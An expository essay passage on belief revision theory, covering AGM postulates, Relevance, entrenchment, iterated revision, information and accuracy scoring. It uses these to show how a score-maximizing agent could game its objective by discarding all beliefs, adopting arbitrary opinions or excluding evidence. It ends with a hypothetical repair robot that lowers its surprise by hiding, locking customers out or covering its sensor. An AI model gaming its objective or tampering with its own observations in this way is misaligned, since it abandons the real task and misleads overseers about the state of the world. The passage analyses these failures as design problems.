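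| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K \* p | The agent does not contradict itself unless p does |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K \* p = K \* q | The wording of p makes no difference |

Vacuity and Recovery are meant to prevent needless loss. Without them, an agent could respond to every contraction by dropping all its beliefs except the tautologies and still satisfy Closure, Success, Inclusion and Extensionality. Vacuity rules this out when the agent doesn't hold the belief to be removed. Recovery is supposed to cover the remaining cases by ensuring that the agent keeps enough to regain its original beliefs if it adds the removed one back.

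Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that an operation satisfies the six contraction postulates exactly when it is a partial meet contraction. The same holds for revision. Two supplementary postulates link revision by "p and q" to revision by p alone:

- K \* (p and q) ⊆ (K \* p) + q
- If ¬q ∉ K \* p, then (K \* p) + q ⊆ K \* (p and q)

*When is an Example a Counterexample?* (2013) calls the six basic revision postulates "much too permissive" on their own and adds these two to restrict revision further. The additions make an agent's choices more orderly, but they don't limit how many beliefs it can give up.

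### Losing everything within the rules

When a sentence s contradicts an agent's old beliefs, full meet revision by s leaves the agent believing only s and its consequences, so K \* s = Cn({s}). The agent first contracts by ¬s, which adds every world where s is true to the worlds it considers possible. It then accepts s, which rules out every world where s is false, including all the worlds it started with. Only the worlds where s is true remain. If an agent with a million beliefs about trains, medicines and its owner's allergies also believed that a bakery was open, then learning that the bakery was closed would make it lose all those beliefs, except any that follow from the bakery being closed.

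This operation satisfies all eight revision postulates. When s conflicts with K, the result is Cn({s}), which contains its own consequences, includes s, is consistent if s is, and does not depend on how s is worded. Inclusion holds because K + s is contradictory and therefore contains every sentence. Vacuity doesn't apply, because it covers only cases without conflict. The supplementary postulates hold because K also rules out "s and t" for any sentence t, so revising by "s and t" gives Cn({s and t}), the same result as revising by s and then adding t. When s doesn't conflict with K, the agent adds s to K, and the postulates hold there too. Rott, in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, calls such a revision "amnesic", and *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) confirms that full meet revision satisfies all eight.

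Contraction can even remove every belief except the tautologies. An agent with finitely many basic beliefs can join them into one sentence k, so that K = Cn({k}). The agent already treats every world where k is true as possible, and full meet contraction by k adds every world where k is false. No world is then ruled out, so K ÷ k = Cn(∅), the set of tautologies. Recovery still holds, because adding k back gives Cn({k}), which is the original K. The other five postulates also hold.

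In the small example, k is "the bakery is open and the ferry is running". To stop believing that both are true, the agent needs to drop only one of the two beliefs, but full meet contraction makes it drop both.

Recovery doesn't prevent this because it guarantees only that the agent can regain its old beliefs by accepting b again. Suppose b is "the bakery is open". After a full meet contraction by b, the agent no longer believes that the ferry is running, but it does believe that if the bakery is open, the ferry is running. It keeps "if b, then x" for each of its old beliefs x, so accepting b again would restore them all. If the agent instead learns that the bakery is closed, these conditionals become useless, since "if the bakery is open, then x" follows from the bakery being closed, whatever x is. For this reason, Rott writes that Recovery's protection disappears completely when contraction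 is only a step toward revision.

### Is minimal change really the idea behind the postulates?

Logicians have often said so. Rott quotes half a dozen such statements, including one by Darwiche and Pearl that calls minimal belief change the "hallmark" of the AGM postulates. He argues that this is a dogma that researchers repeat but do not follow. He points out that when new information contradicts the old beliefs, the AGM revision postulates do not constrain which old beliefs survive.

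Rott also shows that the obvious definition of a minimal change doesn't work. Under that definition, one revision changes less than another if the beliefs it adds or removes are a proper subset of those the other adds or removes. He proves that when new information contradicts the old beliefs, no two consistent belief sets that accept the information can be ranked this way.

The bakery example shows why. If we count logically equivalent sentences as one, the agent's language contains 16 sentences, and it believes eight of them. Suppose it learns that the bakery is closed. If it drops its belief about the ferry, it loses six beliefs and gains two. If it keeps that belief, it loses four and gains four, including "the bakery is closed and the ferry is running". Either way, it changes its mind about eight sentences. A belief the agent keeps combines with the new information to produce new beliefs,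 and those count as changes too.

Counting only the loss of true beliefs does not solve the problem. Rott shows that a revision can keep as many true beliefs as possible only if the agent ends up with an opinion on every question, as the maxichoice agent did about Lisbon. He is describing what the theory contains and takes no position on whether agents ought to be conservative.

Neil Tennant's *On the degeneracy of the full AGM-theory of theory-revision* (2006) attacks the model more directly, giving a general method for producing "bizarre revisions" that satisfy both the basic and the supplementary postulates. In terms of possible worlds, when s contradicts the old beliefs, the postulates allow a single revision by s to end in any non-empty set of worlds where s is true. For example, an agent that believed the bakery was open and learns that it is closed may conclude that the ferry has sunk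 and that it is snowing in Lisbon.

Such revisions can make an agent lose more beliefs than it needs to, which Tennant calls mutilation, or take on beliefs that the new information doesn't warrant, which he calls bloating. Full meet revision causes mutilation, and maxichoice revision causes bloating. A review of his later book *Changes of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the alternative he developed, in which an agent's beliefs form a finite network whose links record which beliefs justify which. Giving up a belief affects others only along those links, so an agent that sees no connection between the bakery and the ferry has no reason to change its belief about the ferry.

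Tennant's criticisms began in 1994 and drew several replies. Olsson's *Recovering From Tennant's Attack on Recovery* answers a 1997 paper. Olsson grants that full meet contraction can satisfy Recovery and still remove unreasonably many beliefs, but says that Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson had emphasized this themselves in 1985. He argues that Recovery may be necessary but not sufficient for keeping the loss small. He adds that an agent who aimed only to lose as little as possible would have to use maxichoice contraction, which is unreasonable for other reasons. He also finds that Tennant's supposed counterexamples to Recovery work only for belief bases, where everyone already knew that Recovery failed.

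Olsson's reply is convincing as a defence of the three authors. They intended the selection function to represent the agent's preferences among remainders, and full meet contraction describes an agent with no such preferences. The model gives sensible results if the agent's preferences are sensible. But a coherence maximizer prefers only a higher score, so the postulates allow the very losses that a designer wanted to prevent.

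### When the protective postulates forbid too much

Recovery also has the opposite fault, because it can force an agent to readopt beliefs it had good reason to drop. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. She then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had a child. Later a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. By Recovery, she must now believe again that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, although her only source for both was the novel.

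The leftover conditionals also cause this problem. After the contraction she still believes "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which she believed only because she thought Cleopatra had a son. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone who once thought George was a mass murderer stops believing that he is a criminal at all. When they learn that George is a shoplifter, and therefore a criminal, they have to conclude that he is a mass murderer.

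Vacuity also has critics. Lin, in *Belief Revision Theory*, adapts an example about three composers. An agent believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. It learns that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots, so it drops its beliefs about their nationalities but still believes that Satie is French. It then learns that Verdi and Satie were compatriots. This is compatible with everything it now believes, since all three could be French. Vacuity therefore requires it to keep believing that Satie is French, and to conclude that Verdi and Bizet are as well. But all three could equally be Italian, and it seems rational to give up the belief that Satie is French.

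A designer therefore can't fix the problem just by enforcing these two postulates more strictly, because they protect some beliefs the agent should drop and fail to protect others it should keep.

### Stronger safeguards for belief bases

One alternative is to apply the rules to a belief base, which doesn't automatically include the consequences of its sentences. In the Cleopatra case, the base contains "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a daughter". When the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had a child, the reader must remove both sentences, and no conditionals remain. If the reader later learns that Cleopatra did have a child, the reader adds only that.

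Recovery fails for belief bases, and Sven Ove Hansson's postulate of Relevance takes its place. For a base A, it says that if q is in A but not in A ÷ p, then there is some set A′ such that

- A ÷ p ⊆ A′ ⊆ A
- A′ does not imply p
- A′ together with q does imply p

In other words, the agent may drop a sentence only if that sentence would help imply p when combined with the sentences it kept and perhaps others it dropped.

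Suppose the base is {b, f}, and the agent gives up b, its belief that the bakery is open. The ferry belief f can't help to imply b, since the only other sentence in the base is b itself. Relevance therefore requires the agent to keep f, whereas full meet contraction of the belief set removed it. If the agent then learns that the bakery is closed, it still believes that the ferry is running.

This protection has two limits. First, Relevance does not apply inside a sentence, so an agent that stores its beliefs as the single sentence "the bakery is open and the ferry is running" must drop the whole sentence to give up b. Joining beliefs into one sentence raised some of the probabilistic coherence scores to their maximum, but here it means the agent can't give up one belief without giving up all of them. Second, an agent that has to stop believing that b and f are both true may drop both sentences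 from the base {b, f}, even though dropping one would be enough. Relevance allows this because each sentence would bring back the conjunction if the other were still there. Full meet contraction of a base always satisfies Relevance, so the postulate prevents unrelated losses but not excessive ones.

A weaker condition, Core-retainment, is easiest to see in consolidation, which removes the contradictions from an inconsistent base. Consolidation works only for bases. A contradiction implies every sentence, so the only inconsistent belief set is the whole language, and it can't show what the agent believed before. *Consolidation via Tacit Culpability Measures* (Ribeiro and Thimm, 2021) states Core-retainment for this case: the agent may delete a sentence only if adding it to some consistent part of the base makes that part inconsistent.

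Core-retainment rules out the empty base whenever the agent holds a sentence that is not part of any conflict, such as the one about the bus stop in the museum notes. But it lets the agent delete every sentence that is part of a conflict. Ribeiro and Thimm call deleting them all "severe consolidation". If the base contains "the bakery is open", "the bakery is closed", "the ferry is running" and "the ferry is not running", severe consolidation deletes all four.

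Core-retainment also allows pointless deletions, as another of Ribeiro and Thimm's examples shows when we put it in terms of the bakery. The base contains these sentences:

1. The bakery is open.
2. The bakery is open or the ferry is running.
3. The bakery is open or the ferry is not running.
4. The bakery is not open.

The agent may delete sentences 1 and 4. Sentences 2 and 3 still imply that the bakery is open, so deleting sentence 1 achieved nothing. Hansson added a postulate called relative closure to forbid this. It requires the agent to keep any sentence of the original base that the remaining sentences still imply. Severe consolidation also satisfies relative closure, so the two conditions together don't rule it out.

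Relevance can also be defined for belief sets. Rohit Parikh proposed dividing a belief set into parts that share no vocabulary and letting new information change only the parts it concerns. News about the bakery would then leave beliefs about the ferry unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that such conditions are compatible with the AGM postulates. However, the conditions don't protect any beliefs when the new information mentions everything, as k does.

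### Ranking beliefs by importance

Gärdenfors proposed that an agent should rank its beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and give up the least useful first. It would then hold on to a law of nature more firmly than to a single fact. He called this ranking epistemic entrenchment. Writing p < q when q is more entrenched than p, the rule for contracting by any p that is not a tautology is that q stays if

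q ∈ K and p < (p or q)

So when the agent gives up its belief that the bakery is open, it keeps its belief that the ferry is running if "the bakery is open or the ferry is running" is more entrenched than "the bakery is open". That seems reasonable, because an agent with independent evidence about the ferry would be surer that at least one of the two beliefs is true than that the bakery is open.

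The result depends on the ranking, though, and Gärdenfors's conditions leave the agent a lot of freedom in choosing one. They let it put every belief that isn't a tautology on the same level. "The bakery is open or the ferry is running" is then no more entrenched than "the bakery is open", so an agent that gives up the bakery belief loses the ferry belief too. This flat ranking produces full meet contraction. An agent that ranks its own beliefs could therefore make itself amnesic by treating them all as equally important, much as an agent that sets its own confidences can remove inconsistency by trusting nobody.

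Rott shows that the entrenchment rule doesn't always drop the least entrenched belief first, although its defenders usually describe it that way. Suppose an agent would sooner give up "the ferry is running" than "if the ferry is running, the bakery is open", and holds "the bakery is open or the ferry is running" more firmly than either. It then learns that the bakery is closed, so it must drop at least one of the first two sentences. The rule sensibly makes it keep "the ferry is running", the less entrenched of the two, and drop the conditional.

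A simpler rule follows the slogan literally by keeping q only if p < q. It avoids Recovery, but it has the unacceptable result that, of any two beliefs that aren't tautologies, the agent can't give up the more entrenched one without losing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a scholar who believes that her car is outside her house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under this rule, if she can give up the first belief alone, she can't give up the second alone. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has yet found a plausible contraction operation for belief sets that doesn't satisfy Recovery.

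### Repeated revision

The postulates so far concern a single change, but an agent in use has to revise its beliefs many times. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four conditions in 1997 for two revisions in a row, by p and then by q:

- **DP1:** If q implies p, then (K \* p) \* q = K \* q.
- **DP2:** If q implies ¬p, then (K \* p) \* q = K \* q.
- **DP3:** If K \* q contains p, then so does (K \* p) \* q.
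- **DP4:** If K \* q does not contain ¬p, then neither does (K \* p) \* q.

DP2 means that if later information overturns something the agent learned, the agent should end up where it would have been without learning it. Full meet revision violates DP2. Suppose the agent, which believes b and f, hears that the bakery is closed and then that it is open after all. Without the false report, it would still believe that the ferry is running, but the false report removed that belief and the correction doesn't restore it. *Iterated belief revision* (2025) points out that full meet revision leaves the agent with only two classes of situations, the ones it now believes possible and everything else, so it has lost the finer ranking it would need to recover the old belief. Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, prove that full meet revision violates DP2 but satisfies the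 other three conditions.

However, DP2 doesn't protect the ferry belief when the agent first learns that the bakery is closed. The agent can still drop everything else at that point, as long as its ranking would restore the old beliefs if the report turned out to be false. If the bakery really is closed, the report is never corrected, so the old beliefs are not restored this way.

Darwiche and Pearl gave an example of this problem. Some people see an animal that looks like a bird, then see that it is red, and then hear from an expert that it isn't a bird. They should still believe that it is red. But natural revision, a method that satisfies all four conditions and changes the agent's ranking as little as possible, makes them give up that belief. The outcome depends on the order in which they learned things. If our agent starts with no beliefs and learns about the bakery first and the ferry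 second, natural revision makes it drop the ferry belief when it hears that the bakery is closed, but it keeps that belief if it learned about the ferry first.

Jin and Thielscher conclude that the AGM and Darwiche–Pearl conditions together are still too permissive. They add a postulate, Independence, which helps with accidental losses of belief by stopping unrelated pieces of information from depending on one another in this way. They show that it is compatible with the other postulates by constructing an operation that satisfies them all.

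But more conservatism is not always better. In one of Rott's examples, an agent believes that Barney is either French or Flemish. It learns that he isn't French, and then that he isn't Flemish. Under natural revision, it still believes he is one or the other, so it concludes that he is French after all.

### An agent that chooses its own inputs

Even a perfect set of postulates would not settle when an agent should give up a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the AGM model as "input-assimilating", meaning that the theory determines an acceptable response to an incoming sentence. Lin similarly defines a revision strategy as a rule for what to believe after any given history of information. People have reasons for giving up a belief, such as finding out that the book it came from is a novel. The postulates do not require a reason, so an agent can contract by any sentence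 it likes.

Even with Relevance in force, an agent that again starts with the base {b, f} can empty it in two steps. It first chooses to contract by b, keeping f as Relevance requires, and then chooses to contract by f. Each step removes only the sentence it has to. An agent with a thousand independent beliefs could discard them all in a thousand such steps without violating any postulate. A coherence maximizer has a motive to do this, because the empty base is the safest one to hold when new information arrives.

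A designer could limit the agent's choice of inputs. In shielded contraction, the agent can give up only the sentences on a fixed list. This would stop it from emptying its base, but it could never withdraw a belief that is not on the list, even a false one. Or the designer could forbid the agent from contracting its beliefs on its own initiative and let it change them only in response to new information. Under the standard Success postulate, it would have to accept whatever it learned. Logicians have good reason to relax that postulate, since real sources can be wrong. In credibility-limited revision, the agent accepts only sentences from a set it considers credible and otherwise leaves its beliefs unchanged. If a maximizer decides which sentences are credible, it can exclude every observation that would lower its score.

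## What happens when the agent is also rewarded for keeping information?

The postulates of belief revision limit how an agent may give up beliefs, but they don't penalize it for losing them. A designer could do that by rewarding the agent for the information it keeps as well as for avoiding contradictions. This stops the agent from emptying its belief base, but it also creates new degenerate solutions, and which one the agent chooses depends on how the designer measures information.

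### Repairing a belief base step by step

Grant and Hunter propose reducing inconsistency by deleting a sentence, weakening it, or splitting it into its parts. They compare how much consistency each step gains with how much information it loses.

Suppose a base contains "The bakery is open and the ferry is running" and "The bakery is closed". Deleting the first sentence resolves the conflict but also loses the belief about the ferry. The agent could instead weaken that sentence to "The ferry is running", or split it in two and delete only the half about the bakery.

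Splitting a sentence doesn't resolve any conflict by itself, and it can make the score worse. If the second sentence were "The bakery is closed and the ferry is not running", the base would contain one minimal conflict before splitting and two afterwards, one about the bakery and one about the ferry. An agent that judged each step separately by counting conflicts would not split the sentence, even though splitting loses no information and allows a more precise repair.

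Doder and Vesic point out that Grant and Hunter don't specify how to weaken a given sentence, and they supply a method. Every sentence that isn't a tautology excludes some possible worlds, and the smallest weakening makes it exclude one fewer. A base is consistent exactly when there is at least one world that no sentence in it excludes. To repair an inconsistent base, the agent therefore picks a world and weakens every sentence that excludes it. Doder and Vesic prove that picking a world that the fewest sentences exclude produces the closest consistent base.

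This works well on the museum notes from earlier: (1) the museum is open; (2) the museum is not open; (3) if the museum is open, its café is open; (4) the café is not open; (5) the number 14 bus stops outside. The notes cover three yes-or-no questions, so there are eight possible worlds. Only sentence 1 excludes the world where the museum and café are closed and the bus stops outside, while at least two sentences exclude each of the other seven. The agent therefore weakens sentence 1 to "Either the museum is open, or the museum and café are closed and the bus stops outside". The other four sentences already imply this, so the agent has the same beliefs as if it had deleted sentence 1.

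The method works less well when the notes leave questions open. Suppose the visitor had written only sentences 1 and 2. Each of the eight worlds makes exactly one of them false, so there are eight equally close repairs. One repair leaves the agent believing that the museum is closed, the café is open and the bus doesn't stop there, although the notes mention neither the café nor the bus. Doder and Vesic prove that minimal weakening always produces a complete base, which leaves only one possible world. They count this in the method's favour because a complete base contains as much information as possible, but this is the same bloating that maxichoice revision causes.

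### Putting a price on each sentence

The simplest reward for keeping information is a fixed number of points, λ, for each sentence. Applied to the museum notes, the score is

score = −(number of minimal conflicts) + λ × (number of sentences kept)

| What the agent keeps | λ = −0.1 | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five sentences | −2.5 | −2 | 3 | 13 |
| All except sentence 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
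| All except sentence 2 | −1.4 | −1 | 3 | 11 |
| Only the sentence about the bus | −0.1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When λ is 0, the empty base ties with the 21 other consistent selections. If the agent is penalized even slightly for holding beliefs, for example because they use memory, λ is negative and the empty base is the only best choice. When λ is between 0 and 2, the agent does best by dropping only sentence 1, which resolves both conflicts. When λ is above 2, the reward for keeping sentence 1 exceeds the penalty for the two conflicts it causes, so the agent keeps all five sentences and both conflicts remain.

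The threshold of 2 applies only to these notes. When the agent deletes a sentence, it gains one point for each conflict the sentence belongs to and loses λ. If the notes also contained "The ferry is running" and "The ferry is not running", deleting either would resolve only one conflict. With λ at 1.5, the agent would repair the notes about the museum but keep the contradiction about the ferry.

With a positive λ below 1, the agent removes every conflict and keeps as many sentences as it consistently can, but the largest consistent selection isn't always the most reasonable one. Suppose the visitor saw the museum open and copied the other notes from an old leaflet. The sensible repair is to keep sentence 1 and drop sentence 2 along with sentence 3 or 4. That leaves three sentences, while dropping only sentence 1 leaves four, so the agent rejects what the visitor saw whenever λ is between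 0 and 2.

The reward also discourages suspending judgement. If the base contains only "The bakery is open" and "The bakery is closed", the agent scores λ for keeping either one and 0 for keeping neither. Even with no evidence for either statement, it scores higher by picking one at random than by leaving the question open.

Keeping a contradiction is sometimes the right choice. Hunter and Konieczny, in *Approaches to Measuring Inconsistent Information* (2005), give the example of a taxpayer who claims six children on one form and none on another. A tax office that deleted either claim would lose useful evidence of fraud. They also argue that contradictory information is different from no information, since a contradiction can prompt someone to investigate. But an agent with a high λ doesn't keep contradictions for this reason. It would keep the two ferry sentences even if a glance at the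 harbour could settle the question.

The agent's behavior also depends on the inconsistency measure. The contension measure counts the basic claims that must be treated as both true and false, and it gives the museum notes a score of 1 instead of 2. With this measure, the agent stops repairing the notes once λ exceeds 1. At λ = 1.5, an agent that counts minimal conflicts drops sentence 1, while an agent that uses contension keeps everything. Grant and Hunter's proof that their measures are pairwise incompatible also covers measures of information. A designer therefore has to choose a measure of inconsistency, choose a measure of information and decide how to weigh them against each other, and each choice can change what the agent believes.

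### Measuring content instead of counting sentences

An agent that can add sentences can score well more easily by adding trivial facts, tautologies or rewordings of what it already believes. Each new sentence that conflicts with nothing earns λ, so the agent can raise its score without limit. It doesn't need to repair the museum notes first, because enough added sentences make up for any number of conflicts.

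Logicians have measures of information that remove the reward for rewording. The oldest come from Claude Shannon's information theory and depend on how many possibilities a message excludes. If a consistent base about n yes-or-no questions leaves w possible worlds, it carries n − log₂ w bits by such a measure. On the three museum questions, "The bus stops outside" leaves four worlds and carries one bit, no matter how often the base repeats it. A base that settles all three questions carries three bits.

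This formula doesn't work for an inconsistent base, which leaves no worlds to count. Hunter and Konieczny object to treating all such bases as equally uninformative, since the museum notes still contain something useful about the bus. Doder and Vesic use a definition from Hunter and Konieczny that covers inconsistent bases as well. Writing Inf(K) for the information in a base K, it includes these conditions:

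- The empty base has no information.
- If K is consistent and already implies a sentence, adding that sentence leaves Inf(K) unchanged.
- If a sentence is consistent with K and does not follow from it, adding the sentence raises Inf(K).
- If K is consistent and implies a contradiction of some new sentence, adding that sentence lowers Inf(K).
- No base has more information than a complete one.

Suppose the score is −Inc(K) + λ × Inf(K), where Inc is any inconsistency measure and λ is positive. A complete base is consistent, so it has the lowest possible inconsistency, and it also has the highest possible information. It therefore has the best score for any λ. A consistent base that leaves a question open scores less, since the agent could add an answer and gain information. The agent no longer has to trade consistency against information, and should adopt an opinion on every question its language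 can express.

Rewarding information stops the agent from getting the best score by believing nothing, but it doesn't determine which beliefs the agent adopts. Every complete belief base contains the maximum amount of information, so they all get the same score. With 100 independent yes-or-no questions, there are 2^100 complete bases, and only one of them has every answer right. An agent with no evidence can get a perfect score by tossing a coin to answer each question.

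### Weighing information against the risk of error

The philosopher Isaac Levi balanced the value of information against the risk of being wrong. Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, illustrates his method with a liquid that will turn red, white or blue after a chemical reaction. Before running the experiment, the agent gives red a probability of 90% and white 9%, which leaves 1% for blue. It can predict one colour, rule out one colour, or make no prediction. The score for accepting an answer A is

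E(A) = Q(A) − q × M(A)

Q(A) is the probability that A is true. M(A) measures how much A leaves open, so a lower M(A) means a more informative answer. Each colour contributes 1/3 here, so M is 1/3 for "red" and 2/3 for "red or white". The number q is the agent's boldness, or how much risk it will accept for a more informative answer.

| What the agent accepts | q = 0.02 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.3 | q = 3 |
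|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.893 | 0.833 | 0.800 | −0.100 |
| Red or white | 0.977 | 0.857 | 0.790 | −1.010 |
| No prediction | 0.980 | 0.800 | 0.700 | −2.000 |
| A contradiction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A very cautious agent makes no prediction, a slightly bolder one rules out blue, and above q = 0.27 the agent predicts red. At q = 3 it does best by accepting a contradiction, such as "The liquid is both red and white". A contradiction is certainly false, but it rules out every possibility, and an agent this bold values that more than avoiding error. Levi therefore limits q to at most 1, which ensures that a contradiction never beats making no prediction.

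Within that limit, the agent has no reason to adopt arbitrary opinions. If all three colours were equally likely, predicting one would score (1 − q)/3. Making no prediction would score 1 − q, which is higher for any q below 1, whereas a measure of information alone would favour predicting a colour.

Levi's method also discourages padding, because it rewards only answers to the agent's question. The *Isaac Levi memorial for IJAR special issue* explains that fixing the question lets an investigator separate the relevant parts of an answer from the rest. For example, an agent asking about the liquid's colour gets no reward for facts about bus routes.

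These benefits depend on two external constraints. Someone other than the agent has to fix the question, because an agent that chose its own could pick one with many possible answers, one of which it was already almost sure of. The probabilities also have to reflect evidence. An agent that could set them freely would give red a probability of 1 and predict it without risk.

According to *The value of truth and the value of information* (2006), Levi considers both truth and information when an agent adds a belief, but only information when it removes one. This makes sense if the agent already has a reason to remove something, since dropping a belief can't introduce a new error. In *Contraction* (2006), Arló-Costa and Levi accordingly describe contraction, the removal of beliefs, as aiming to lose as little informational value as possible. But an agent that cared only about informational value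 would never choose to give up a valuable belief, so it would need another reason to do so.

### Beliefs with costs and benefits

In *Rational Belief Revision* (1991), the computer scientist Jon Doyle argues that the reason to conserve beliefs is economic rather than logical, because beliefs are useful in deciding what to do and take resources to acquire. Logic concerns whether beliefs are consistent and inferences are sound, and an agent can satisfy both requirements while believing very little. Doyle therefore proposes that an agent should rank the possible results of a revision by its overall preferences and choose one that is ranked below no other.

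Doyle proves that such an agent can violate several AGM postulates, including Vacuity and Recovery. Suppose it believes that the ferry is running but would prefer not to believe it. If someone asks it to give up a belief about the bakery that it doesn't hold, Vacuity requires it to change nothing. But Doyle's rule lets it choose any smaller belief set that doesn't contain the bakery belief, so it drops the ferry belief.

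Doyle also proves that all eight AGM postulates for contraction hold if the agent always prefers believing more to believing less. This same preference makes complete theories attractive. He calls it generally plausible but occasionally dubious. For example, Winston Smith in George Orwell's *1984* would be safer not knowing certain facts, because he will be tortured if he reveals them. Some knowledge is also harmful only when it is incomplete. It may be painful, for instance, to learn of a spouse's affair without enough evidence for a divorce.

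This approach lets a designer give beliefs different values, which fixes some of the problems with counting. If the visitor's own sighting of the open museum is worth more than two lines from a leaflet, the agent will keep the sighting. Doyle prefers combining values to ranking sets of beliefs by their most valuable member. Under that ranking, an agent would discard a thousand good beliefs to keep one that was slightly better than any of them.

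However, Doyle's theory doesn't specify what the agent should prefer. A coherence maximizer that is also penalized for using memory can satisfy the theory by choosing the empty belief set, which it most prefers. Under the theory, a rule against losing beliefs needs a source of value, which the designer has to supply.

### Rewarding accuracy

A designer could instead reward beliefs for being close to the truth. Philosophers who study this idea usually work with credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. The Brier score penalizes a credence by the square of its distance from the truth. If a claim is true, the penalty is 0.04 for a credence of 0.8 and 0.16 for a credence of 0.6.

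These scores work well when every agent has to answer the same questions. Carr's *Epistemic Expansions* (2015) examines what happens when an agent can also choose which claims to have credences about. If its total penalty is the sum of the individual penalties, every uncertain belief makes the total worse, while having no opinion adds no penalty, just as perfect accuracy would. The best policy is therefore to have credences only in tautologies and contradictions.

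Averaging the penalties doesn't solve this. An agent with a credence of 0.8 in one truth has an average penalty of 0.04, and adding a credence of 0.6 in another truth raises the average to 0.10. The agent can tell that it would gain by dropping the second belief without knowing whether either claim is true, because it expects a penalty of 0.16 on the first and 0.24 on the second. It can keep improving its expected average by dropping whatever it is least sure of, until it has only beliefs it is certain about.

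Pruss (2025) describes a different problem, caused by averaging across people. Suppose an agent wants to raise the average accuracy of everyone who exists, and is unsure whether anyone else does. If there is one other person, the agent's own accuracy counts for only half of the average, so its errors matter less in that case. Starting from a credence of 1/2 that the other person exists, the agent does best by moving to 1/3, and then by the same reasoning to 1/5 and 1/9, becoming ever more certain that it is alone without any new evidence.

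Carr also considers adding up rewards instead of penalties. Each new credence then raises the total unless it is as inaccurate as possible, so the agent gains by forming opinions on everything. An agent with no opinion on a claim or its negation would score higher even by becoming certain of both, though it could do better with consistent credences.

Her last proposal treats having no opinion the same as being as undecided as possible. For a yes-or-no question, this means a credence of 0.5, which has a penalty of 0.25 whatever the answer. The credence of 0.8 in a truth then earns 0.21, and the credence of 0.6 earns 0.09. A credence of 0.6 in a falsehood loses 0.11. The agent no longer gains automatically from having fewer opinions or more. But there may be no single way to be as undecided as possible. For example, the most undecided credence that the liquid is red is 1/2 if the options are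 "red" and "not red", but 1/3 if the options are red and two other colours.

Under this proposal, an agent can still score well through the sheer quantity of its credences. *Repugnant Accuracy* (Talbot 2019) compares the problem with Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" in ethics. If we judge populations by their total welfare, then for any population of happy people, some vastly larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better. Talbot imagines one agent that is almost certain of all the wisdom humanity will ever acquire, and another that has only credences barely better than chance about whether there are particles at arbitrary points in space and time. If we judge agents by their total accuracy, the second agent does better if it has enough of these credences.

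Under Carr's last proposal, an agent earns 0.25 for being certain of a truth and about 0.001 for having a credence of 0.501 in one. So it scores higher by holding 251 such barely accurate opinions about particles than by being certain of one truth.

Averaging avoids this result but implies that an agent certain of one truth, with no other beliefs, is as good as an omniscient one. Talbot also rejects counting only highly accurate credences as valuable. If credences below 0.9 in a truth had negative value, adding enough credences of 0.89 in truths would be worse than becoming certain of a falsehood.

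Talbot's own solution is to give accurate beliefs about boring subjects, such as the number of dust motes on a desk, either no value or infinitesimal value. This is plausible, and a designer could apply it by giving an agent a list of subjects that matter. But it weakens the case for coherence. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 that the number of dust motes is even and 0.7 that it is odd. Whether the number is even or odd, the agent's total Brier penalty is 0.58, and changing both credences to 0.5 would reduce the penalty to 0.50. Philosophers use this kind of guaranteed improvement to argue that credences should be coherent. But if accuracy about dust is worth nothing, the agent gains nothing from the change. Talbot proves that his distinction is incompatible with the standard version of the argument, and he concludes that accuracy cannot justify requiring every agent to be coherent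 about everything.

According to Talbot, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew accepts the repugnant conclusion because he thinks every way of avoiding it has equally implausible consequences. Pettigrew also argues that we should judge whether an agent's credences are rational by comparing them only with other credences about the same claims. For a designer, this means fixing the list of questions in advance. The agent then can't gain by dropping difficult questions or adding easy ones, and under the Brier score it expects to do best by reporting its actual credences. But somebody still has to choose questions worth answering, and scoring the agent depends on evidence about which answers are true.

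## What if the agent can change its evidence instead of its beliefs?

An accuracy score makes an agent track the truth only if the agent can't control the evidence that decides the score. An agent that can move around and handle objects has some control over that evidence. When its beliefs and observations don't match, it can revise the beliefs, but it can also avoid the observations or change what it will observe.

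### Three ways to remove a mismatch

A hypothetical repair robot works in a building with two rooms, a workshop and a storeroom. A sensor on the workshop door registers each minute whether a customer has come in. Customers arrive at random, in half of all minutes. Nobody ever enters the storeroom. The robot starts in the workshop, believing there is a 90% chance of a customer each minute, and its only aim is to be surprised as little as possible. Its surprise at an observation is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that observation, so its surprise is 0.11 in a minute with a customer and 2.30 in a minute without one.

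| What the robot does | Average surprise per minute |
|---|---|
| Keeps its belief | 1.20 |
| Revises its belief to 50% | 0.69 |
| Moves to the storeroom and predicts that nobody will come | 0 |
| Locks the workshop door and predicts that nobody will come | 0 |
| Covers the sensor and predicts that it will register nobody | 0 |

The last three options all score better than revising the belief, which is what a designer would want the robot to do, because no belief about random arrivals can bring the average below 0.69. The robot can avoid the customers by staying in the storeroom, keep them out by locking the door, or change only the record of their arrivals by covering the sensor. Nothing gets repaired in any of these three cases.

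Surprise here is the same quantity as surprisal in Richardson's framework. Holding a model's confidence in its data fixed makes surprisal a useful training loss, but an agent that can act can still choose which data it gets.

### The dark-room problem

Some scientists think living things minimize surprise. The best-known version of this idea is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle. According to a related family of theories, called predictive processing, the mind's basic aim is to reduce errors in its predictions.

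To calculate its surprise at an observation o, an agent would have to consider every hidden state of the world that might have caused o, which is usually impossible. Free energy, F, is a substitute that the agent can calculate. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) gives the standard formula in two equivalent forms:

F = D(q(s) ‖ p(s | o)) − ln p(o)

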